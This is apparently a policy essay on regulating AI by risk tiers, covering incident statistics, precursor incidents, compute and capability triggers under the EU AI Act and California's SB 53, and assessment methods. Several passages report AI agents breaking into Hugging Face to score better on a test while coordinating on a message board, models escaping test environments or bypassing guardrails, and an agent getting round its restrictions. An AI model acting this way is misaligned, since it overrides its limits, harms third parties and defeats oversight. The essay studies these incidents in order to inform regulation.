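It is also unclear who should be assessed. The person deploying the AI system is the criminal, who will not apply for a certificate. That leaves the developer of the voice-cloning tool, the victim's bank and perhaps the phone company to prevent the fraud. Measuring these scams is no easier, because fraudsters do not declare their attempts and people rarely report failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by comparing the harm with a broad population instead of the people criminals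 had targeted.

The average rate of harm can fall even as harm to vulnerable users rises. Suppose teenagers account for 5% of a chatbot's conversations with distressed users, and the chatbot replies badly in 10% of conversations with teenagers and adults alike. An update cuts the rate to 5% for adults but raises it to 20% for teenagers. The overall rate falls from 10% to 5.75%, so the developer reports a success even though the rate of bad replies to teenagers has doubled. These numbers are invented, but the self-harm estimates also made no distinction by age, and most of the high-profile suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a role involved teenagers.

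Some of these harms never produce an event to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion build up slowly and are rarely reported. None of the incidents came with a child's own account. To learn much about such harms, a scheme would have to survey users or follow the same users for months.

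Cyber attacks are hard to sort this way because the same widely deployed model can help with a clumsy phishing email and with an attack on a power grid. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists reported attacks in which criminals or states used or probably used AI: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Attacks may have grown this fast, but the counts show, in the site's words, "what got noticed and written up", and only 57 of the 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers. Nobody knows how many attacks were attempted, so a rate can't be calculated.

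The developer can refuse requests and ban accounts, and potential victims can install updates, but neither can prevent all the attacks alone. Splitting both fraud and cyber attacks across tiers would make more sense than forcing each into a single tier. A bank can count how much its customers lose to scams that use cloned voices, and a developer can test how much its model would help a skilled attacker.

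### How many firms a study would need

Suppose 5% of firms that use AI have a serious incident each year, and a regulator hopes that a baseline scheme will reduce this to 4%. It would need about 6,700 certified firms and 6,700 similar uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the study's power), using a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty (5% significance). The number in each group is:

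n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With rates of 5% and 4%, this works out as 7.85 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001. The groups have to be large because the regulator has to distinguish about 335 incidents from 268, and chance alone could easily move that difference by 20 or 30.

| Change in the yearly incident rate | Firms needed in each group |
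|---|---|
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 |
| 5% to 4% | 6,700 |
| 0.5% to 0.4% | 70,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 470,000 |

Cyber Essentials issues about 46,000 certificates a year. An AI scheme of similar size could be large enough to detect either of the falls from 5%, but it would be too small to detect the fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, or even a halving of a harm that affects one firm in 10,000.

Poor reporting makes this harder. If both groups reported only half their incidents, the regulator would see rates of 2.5% and 2%, and would need about 13,800 firms in each group. The problem would be worse if certified firms noticed more of their incidents, as they seem to in cyber security. If they reported three quarters of their incidents and uncertified firms reported half, the certified group would show a rate of 3% against 2.5%, and a scheme that prevents a fifth of incidents would appear to increase them.

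### What a clean record can prove

We hope the number of catastrophes stays at zero. Suppose each system has the same yearly chance p of causing one. The chance of seeing none in n independent system-years (one system running for one year) is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n system-years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe.

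If twenty frontier systems ran for ten years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate would be 3/200, or 1.5% per system each year. At that rate, we would expect three catastrophes a decade from those twenty systems. The true rate could be far lower, but ten years of data would be too little to establish that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, or 1,500 years for twenty systems. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, even that rate means an average of 100 deaths per system each year.

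Counting every copy of a model gets to 30,000 system-years faster only to the extent that the copies fail independently. Suppose developers release ten models, and 3,000 firms use each of them for a year without a catastrophe. If the danger comes from how each firm sets up its copy, this might be close to 30,000 independent system-years. But if a flaw in a model would lead to catastrophe whichever firm ran it, all 3,000 copies share that flaw, and the year provides only ten independent observations. The upper bound on the share of models with such a flaw is then about 26%. Real risks lie somewhere in between, because firms give the same model different tools and permissions.

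Copies can also act together. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to do better on a cyber security test. Mills reports that they coordinated on a message board. Treating each agent as an independent trial would have been badly misleading.

A record of years without incident also goes out of date. A model that cannot help with a pathogen will have a perfect record on pathogens, but that record is no guide to a successor that can help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable model that the company used only internally. Customers' experience with weaker models would have been little help in predicting the intrusion, and a count of customer deployments would have left out the model responsible. Old evidence stays more useful for the lender,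 which can run last year's applications through a new model and compare the decisions.

### Heinrich's triangle and the Texas City refinery

Smaller incidents might stand in for catastrophes that are too rare to count. People in industrial safety have argued about this since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich used insurance data to propose that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

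Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, separates two claims that people take from the triangle. The first is that less serious injuries are more common, and the second is that cutting minor injuries by, say, 20% will cut major injuries by 20%. Manuele (2017) calls the second claim a myth and describes unsuccessful attempts to find Heinrich's original research.

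Injury data from American construction fit the second claim badly. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, a study of construction accidents, reports that the rate of non-fatal injuries fell dramatically between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate levelled off. If the ratio of non-fatal injuries to deaths were fixed, both rates would have fallen together.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) covers 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Before adjustment for hours worked and other kinds of incident, every kind of lesser incident predicted a higher chance of a death at the same mine in the following year, which is consistent with Heinrich's triangle. But large mines have more incidents of every kind, and after the adjustment, less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths. Each permanently disabling injury still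 raised the odds of a death by 37%. Each reportable event that injured nobody, such as an explosion, roof fall or long-burning fire, raised them by 2%. Yorio and Moore conclude that the triangle does exist in some form, depending on how one classifies severity, but their results give little reason to expect that preventing minor injuries such as sprained ankles would reduce deaths.

*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched injury records with major accident reports for 1,086 American facilities handling dangerous chemicals. After adjusting for the hazards at each site, it found no reliable link between everyday injury rates and major accidents. The unadjusted comparison was misleading. Facilities that had had an accident involving deaths, evacuations or serious damage had everyday injury rates 24% lower than the rest, largely because poultry processors,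 for example, have many injuries but fewer dangerous chemicals than oil refineries. Only 53 facilities had had such an accident, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

The best-known case is the March 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, then reviewed safety at all five of BP's American refineries. BP had reduced personal injuries, which mostly come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. It had also used injury rates as its main measure of process safety, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. The panel concluded that this had created a "false sense of confidence". Its finding concerns how BP measured risk, because the panel was not investigating what caused the accident. Panel member Isadore Rosenthal also co-wrote the chemical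 plant study, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with complaints about wrong or offensive answers. Training that makes a chatbot more accurate and polite may not reduce how much it would help a terrorist. Some safety practitioners believe that a company that is careful about small risks will also be careful about large ones, and these studies do not rule that out. But a regulator should ask for evidence that this is true of a particular company before accepting its falling complaint rate as reassurance about catastrophic risks.

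### When a small incident is a precursor

Some small incidents are warning signs of large ones. In the construction study, safety experts examined 38 cases without knowing how each had ended. The work plan was missing, inadequate or not followed in 92% of serious or fatal accidents, 75% of near misses that could have been serious, and 23% of minor injuries. A direct safeguard against the hazard, such as a physical barrier, was missing in every serious accident and every serious near miss, but in only 8% of minor injuries.

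The result on safeguards is weaker than it looks, because the researchers defined a serious near miss partly by the absence of a direct safeguard. The result on work plans does not have this problem, but with only 12 or 13 cases in each group, the study could easily have missed real differences between near misses and serious accidents. The study also cites Dutch research by Bellamy, which found that fatal and non-fatal accidents share causes when they involve the same hazard. This suggests that a refinery can learn about explosions from a small gas leak, but not from a fall on the stairs.

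The equivalent in AI is an incident that gets past a safeguard that is also meant to prevent a catastrophe. How worrying the incident is also depends on what limited the damage. It is partly good news if a second safeguard worked as intended, but if the damage was small only because the model was not capable enough or nobody malicious was involved, the same failure could be catastrophic next time. I would call an incident a precursor when a relevant safeguard failed and only luck or the model's lack of ability kept the harm small.

 

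By this standard, a model giving a tester usable help with a pathogen is a precursor to something much worse, even though the tester harms nobody, but a chatbot's rude remark is not. An employee who publishes customers' photographs by mistake creates a privacy problem for the company. If an AI agent posts the same photographs after getting around its restrictions, the weakness that let it do so could also matter for loss of control.

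Telling these cases apart requires knowing what went wrong, which public databases often do not record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar harm, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. That definition is right for collecting reports but too broad for deciding which of them deserve urgent attention.

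Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models, for example, bypassed guardrails or escaped test environments. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape in 1.5% of test runs in which it could not complete the task any other way. That percentage is useful for comparing models on the same test, but it does not show how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use.

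Precursors can also be easy to miss at the time. OpenAI's technical report describes unexpected behaviour by agents in its test environment in May and early July 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The Baker Panel found that BP could have identified many of its weaknesses from earlier incidents, including some at its Grangemouth site in Scotland in 2000, and that BP's system probably led to under-reporting of near misses. A scheme that punishes companies for each precursor they report would also encourage under-reporting. An absence of reported precursors is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a catastrophe might happen without any precursor.

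Reducing the number of true precursors should reduce catastrophic risk, provided that each one does not become more dangerous. Suppose models escape their test environments 100 times a year, and each escape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. The yearly risk is about 1%. If better safeguards cut the number of escapes to 10 a year, the risk falls to 0.1%. But if the next models are capable enough to raise the chance per escape to 1 in 1,000, the risk returns to 1%, even though the incident count has fallen by 90%.

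## Setting and revising the triggers for each tier

If a more capable model makes each escape ten times as dangerous, a scheme that moves developers into its top tier only after incidents rise will move them too late. It has to sort companies and systems by something observable before any harm occurs. Existing laws and company policies use four triggers: what a system is for, how much computation went into training a model, what the model can do, and how large the company is.

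### Sorting by use

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). It classifies systems mainly by how they are used. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and its Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. A company that supplies a system for one of these areas must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and make sure people can oversee it. For most other systems, the main duty is to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

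This trigger suits the lender because the list includes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy. The lender knows what it will use a system for before buying it, and the duties are sensible ways to catch unfair refusals.

A trigger based on a list of uses works badly for a general-purpose model. The developer of a frontier model can't know whether each customer will use it to write poems or malware, and a criminal won't declare a high-risk use. The list also leaves out any harmful use that lawmakers have not yet thought of.

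Companies can game it by understating what a system does. The Act exempts a listed system that only does a narrow or preparatory task, and the supplier is the first to judge whether its own system qualifies. A firm might say that its software only sorts job applications for a human to read, even though the human never reads past the top ten. But the Act always counts a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, so the lender couldn't claim this exemption.

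National authorities supervise these uses, and for a bank that usually means its financial regulator. They will have to wait, though, because amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
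| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also simplified the duties of smaller organisations and extended the bans to uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly bought itself time. In December 2026 the EU can therefore enforce its rules against the developer of a frontier model, but the lender has another year before its high-risk duties begin. (Ordinary laws against discrimination still apply to it.)

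### Sorting by training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Regulators like this trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Poor performance on a test also can't lower it.

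The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less risky than the threshold implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify this.

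The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to systemic-risk models. Under that chapter, developers whose models meet the compute trigger must define their own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and explain them to the AI Office.

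California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its line ten times higher and covers only catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, summarises this as one event that would probably kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The law has two levels:

| | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
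| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, adopts California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both states impose duties only on developers, and that New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

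Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify* as a way out of a dilemma. If governments regulate AI too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, society stays exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Covering the right companies matters because a developer outside the law contributes no evidence.

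A law can also cover the right company but miss an important incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. This excludes most precursors, the incidents regulators most need to hear about. The month after the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

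### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that some of the models below that figure had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic staff later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text.

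Suppose a frontier model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train:

| Rule | Does the model trigger it? |
|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Yes, it is eight times over the line |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Only if somebody supplies it for a listed use |
| SB 53's transparency report for each frontier model | No |
| SB 53's safety framework | Not by itself, but the developer needs one if it is large and another of its models is over the line |
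| The RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 |

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because Kaplan said "most", not "all". Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that the company's larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk and critical incidents in terms of frontier models. Anthropic could therefore leave a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations out of its framework and skip the transparency report, and it would have no duty to tell the state if the model escaped. It publishes safety reports on such models voluntarily, but a competitor could choose not to.

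The EU's lower threshold is safer for now. A frontier model would have to use less than a tenth of the compute in California's threshold to fall below it, and the Commission could still designate that model. Kaplan disclosed no exact figures but reportedly said that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, so the EU's margin may not last.

The disclosure also affects the argument over a draft federal bill, reportedly written by Anthropic, that would use the 10²⁵ threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

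Sacks also said the proposed threshold was about 100 times below leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's statement, four days after Sacks's latest remarks, suggests the gap is less than tenfold for some frontier models.

Sacks's worry about small companies is stronger. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. The lower threshold will catch some start-ups whose models are unremarkable, and the higher one already misses models at the frontier, so no single number avoids both errors.

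Outsiders also find compute hard to check. Nesov first guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations by the formula above. After Kaplan's disclosure, he revised this to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. These two reasonable guesses fall on opposite sides of California's threshold.

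A developer can stay below a training-compute threshold in several ways. One is distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers so that it gains ability without repeating the large model's training. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate such training data, and the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered expensive distilled models. A developer can also run a finished model for longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding to its training compute.

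### Sorting by company size

A revenue trigger spares companies that could not afford to comply. It is also easy to check, since companies already report revenue for tax. SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its AI research in a small subsidiary.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A start-up with no revenue that has raised $3 billion can afford twenty runs of 10²⁶ operations each. A fast-growing company also gets up to a year's grace, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. Until it passes the revenue threshold, it only has to publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

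A proposed Californian ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows how to widen the test. Its size criteria include raising more than $1 billion for AI development and spending more than $500 million a year on AI research. It would add a separate requirement about capability.

Total spending on compute would be another useful trigger. According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That would pay for about 70 runs of 10²⁶ operations at the prices above, although much of it presumably goes on serving customers and running experiments. This trigger would put a company spending at that rate in the top tier even if it kept every model just below the threshold. But, like revenue, it would miss a dangerous model built by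 a small company.

### Sorting by capability, and who decides

It would be better to sort models by their dangerous capabilities, because a capability trigger applies regardless of how efficient a model is. Many developers have published safety frameworks that list certain capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards they will require. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

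It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Forum describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Suppose 3 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 30 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 40. If the threshold is 15 points, the trial can't show whether the model has crossed it.

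The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. The model moves up a tier if the company must show that it is below the threshold, but stays where it is if somebody else must show that it is above. Anthropic took the cautious approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It activated stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that the model had done so.

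Anthropic still made that decision itself. Under its policy at the time, its chief executive and its "Responsible Scaling Officer" had the final say. SB 53 likewise requires large developers to describe their thresholds but doesn't set any. Crossing a threshold may force a developer to delay a profitable release, so it has a reason to test less rigorously or interpret ambiguous results in its own favor. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on a later model, agrees with the safety level Anthropic chose but argues that the company's process is breaking down and may not get the next decision right.

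A regulator can't fix this by adopting a general score. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. A ten-point rise on a benchmark might be trivial or enormous. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan objects that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer could use more reinforcement learning to make its model more capable while staying within a perplexity limit.

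Thresholds should name specific tasks, such as taking over a well-defended company network without human help. Someone other than the developer should decide unclear cases, and a model should stay in the higher tier until they do.

### Three cases

The first case is a bank's chatbot, built on a frontier model. In the second, a firm with 30 employees trains a specialised model to design viral proteins, using 5 × 10²³ operations. In the third, a developer with $2 billion in revenue releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It took 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train and performs as well as last year's frontier models.

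| Trigger | Bank's chatbot | Small firm's specialised model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use (EU) | High-risk only if it assesses borrowers or has another listed use | Not on the list | Depends on what each user does |
| Compute above 10²⁵ (EU) | The model's developer has the duties | Not caught | Caught |
| Compute above 10²⁶ (California, New York) | The developer has the duties, if its model is over the line | Not caught | Not caught |
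| Revenue above $500 million | The bank may pass, but it isn't a frontier developer | Not caught | Large enough, but needs a model over 10²⁶ |
| Dangerous capability | The developer should test for it | Caught, if anybody tests | Caught by a fixed threshold |

The bank's chatbot is fairly easy to classify. If it only answers questions about opening hours and lost cards, the bank has to tell customers that it is an AI. If the bank later uses it to assess loan applicants, it enters the high-risk tier. A company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The bank would then have to document a model it did not build, and would need the developer's help to do so.

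Fine-tuning (further training on the bank's own data) rarely changes this. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 2 × 10²⁵. A bank that used 10²¹ operations would be 20,000 times below it. SB 53 counts fine-tuning compute but has no separate threshold for companies that only fine-tune. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set one at $10 million in fine-tuning costs (California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

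The small firm's model meets almost none of the triggers, because its training used too little compute, its developer is too small, and it may not be the kind of model the laws cover. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that SB 53 covers only models designed for generality of output, so a protein model would fall outside the law even with a thousand times the compute. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have a similar gap. Only a capability trigger would cover the small firm's model, and no law described here requires the firm to run the capability test.

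One solution is a lower compute threshold for dangerous subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The small firm would have exceeded the lower threshold. This need not be expensive, because the firm could be required to take one test instead of being placed in the top tier.

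### When last year's frontier becomes common

Open-weight models are the hardest case because they are less capable than frontier models but harder to control. Their developers can't ban users or withdraw a model after release, and users can often remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. If an open-weight model matches one that needed strict protection last year, the same ability is now available without that protection.

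Compute lines lose track of such a model as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 get about three times as much from the same compute. Suppose that happened every year, starting from a dangerous ability that first required 2 × 10²⁶ operations:

| Years later | Operations needed | Over California's line? | Over the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
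| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

To keep catching this ability, regulators would have to lower the compute threshold by two thirds every year, and the tier would soon cover many small companies. To keep covering only the few leading developers, they would have to raise the threshold as those developers used more compute, and models with the dangerous ability would fall below it sooner. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favors a narrow law with a regularly updated definition of "frontier". That would limit costs, but the definition would follow the leading companies, and a pathogen made with an older model's help would be just as deadly.

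Keeping every such model in the top tier forever doesn't make sense either. If criminals can already download twenty models that find flaws in old software, a multi-million-dollar audit of the twenty-first will prevent very little. The total danger has still grown because more people can find those flaws, so the effort should move to other defences. Firms can install fixes faster, as the NCSC now advises, and a baseline scheme can require it. For biological risks, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

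A regulator should therefore relax a tier only when the ability is widely available and other defences against it are working. Availability alone would be a bad test, partly because a company that wanted to escape an audit could release an open-weight model and then point out that the ability was now common.

Someone also needs the power to make these changes. The Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first review is due by 1 January 2027, and further reviews are due every year after that (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, but legislators removed that power.

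The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the review to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good criteria, but they favour compute over capability, and Kaplan's disclosure shows that compute is harder for outsiders to verify than it seemed. According to the law's own findings, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future (California Legislature's *California SB 53*, 2025).

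In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. These would give the small firm some duties, but they are not yet law. Congress is also considering three frontier AI bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

A scheme could make revision routine by using compute and subject matter only to decide which models must be tested, and using the test result to decide the tier. A low compute threshold would then do little harm, because an unremarkable model would need only one test. The regulator would review the thresholds and the list of dangerous tasks every year, and sooner after a serious precursor or a disclosure like Kaplan's. Any relaxation would expire unless the regulator renewed it, so a missed review would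 restore the stricter rule. The Pentagon's CMMC scheme still uses a list of requirements from 2020, which shows how easily requirements can otherwise go years without an update.

Companies need notice of new duties. A few months is usually reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can restrict the model in the meantime. The developer of an open-weight model should instead take the test before release, against the thresholds then in force, because no one can recall the released copies if the thresholds are later revised.

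## Choosing tests, access and assessors for each AI tier

Besides the trigger that determines which companies it examines, a scheme must specify what those companies have to prove and who checks it. An assessor can judge our lender largely from its past decisions. A frontier developer's clean record proves little about rare catastrophes, so its assessor has to examine the models, the safeguards and the company, mostly through information the company controls.

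### Proof for routine harms

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. The standard requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, put somebody in charge of them, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside certifier reviews the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year.

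If our lender holds this certificate, it has a routine for finding unfair refusals and someone responsible for acting on them. The certificate does not show that the lender's model treats women fairly, because the standard sets no maximum gap between men and women. As with ISO 27001, the organisation largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. The standard also fits almost any organisation. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, so a lender and a frontier developer can hold the same certificate while posing very different risks.

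Conformity assessment checks a product against legal requirements before it goes on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a credit-scoring system will do this check itself, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, so the mark will mean only that the supplier considers the system compliant. The Act requires an outside assessor only in some cases, mainly certain biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already need one. By contrast, even the basic level of Cyber Essentials requires an outside assessor to mark the applicant's answers.

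Product testing gives more direct evidence. A tester could send the lender's model 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. Suppose the model refuses only the woman in 30 pairs and only the man in 10. If the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a split this uneven about 0.2% of the time, so the result would be strong evidence of bias.

But the test can miss indirect discrimination. If the model marks people down for gaps in employment, and more women than men have such gaps, changing the sex on the form doesn't remove the gap. To detect this, the lender would have to monitor the system in use by comparing how often it refuses men and women who were equally able to repay. Monitoring also shows whether the results change when the developer updates the model. However, it detects harm only after someone has suffered it, so a sensible scheme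 would require both the test and monitoring.

| Proof | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has working routines for managing AI risks | Whether any particular system performs well |
| Conformity assessment | The supplier, or sometimes an outside assessor, considers the system compliant | Faults that the supplier did not notice or admit |
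| Product test | How one version performed on chosen cases | Untested cases and later updates |
| Monitoring in use | How the system treats real people | Harm that nobody records |

No published study appears to link ISO/IEC 42001 certification to fewer AI incidents. A proper study of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses is not yet possible, because those duties have not begun. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms would have the same selection problem as the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials.

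A single standard is also unlikely to suit every system. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts. Some thought standards made assessors' work clearer and more consistent, while others found that standards limited what an assessor would look at. The paper recommends general standards alongside ones tailored to particular uses. For our lender, this could mean a short list of requirements that applies to every firm, plus the paired test and regular refusal figures. A customer would learn more from the test and the figures than from a management certificate, and a small lender could probably get the test results from its supplier.

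### Finding out whether an AI baseline works

Cyber Essentials is more than ten years old, but it is still unclear how many attacks it prevents. An AI scheme could avoid this uncertainty by admitting firms in random order, and large buyers could do the same with their suppliers.

Suppose a regulator wants 660 firms with customer service chatbots to meet a new baseline. It could divide them by lottery into three waves of 220 and certify one wave a year. During the first year, it would compare the 220 certified firms with the 440 still waiting.

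Staggering the scheme's rollout matters even more for AI than for cyber security because the product keeps changing. If a developer releases a much better model halfway through the year, the improvement would look like an effect of the scheme in a before-and-after study. In a staggered trial, both groups would get the new model, so its effect would not be mistaken for the scheme's.

Somebody other than the certified firm should record the outcome. The regulator could pay testers to pose as customers, put 50 standard questions to each chatbot and mark the answers without knowing which firms had certified. The number of firms needed in each group is then:

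firms = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

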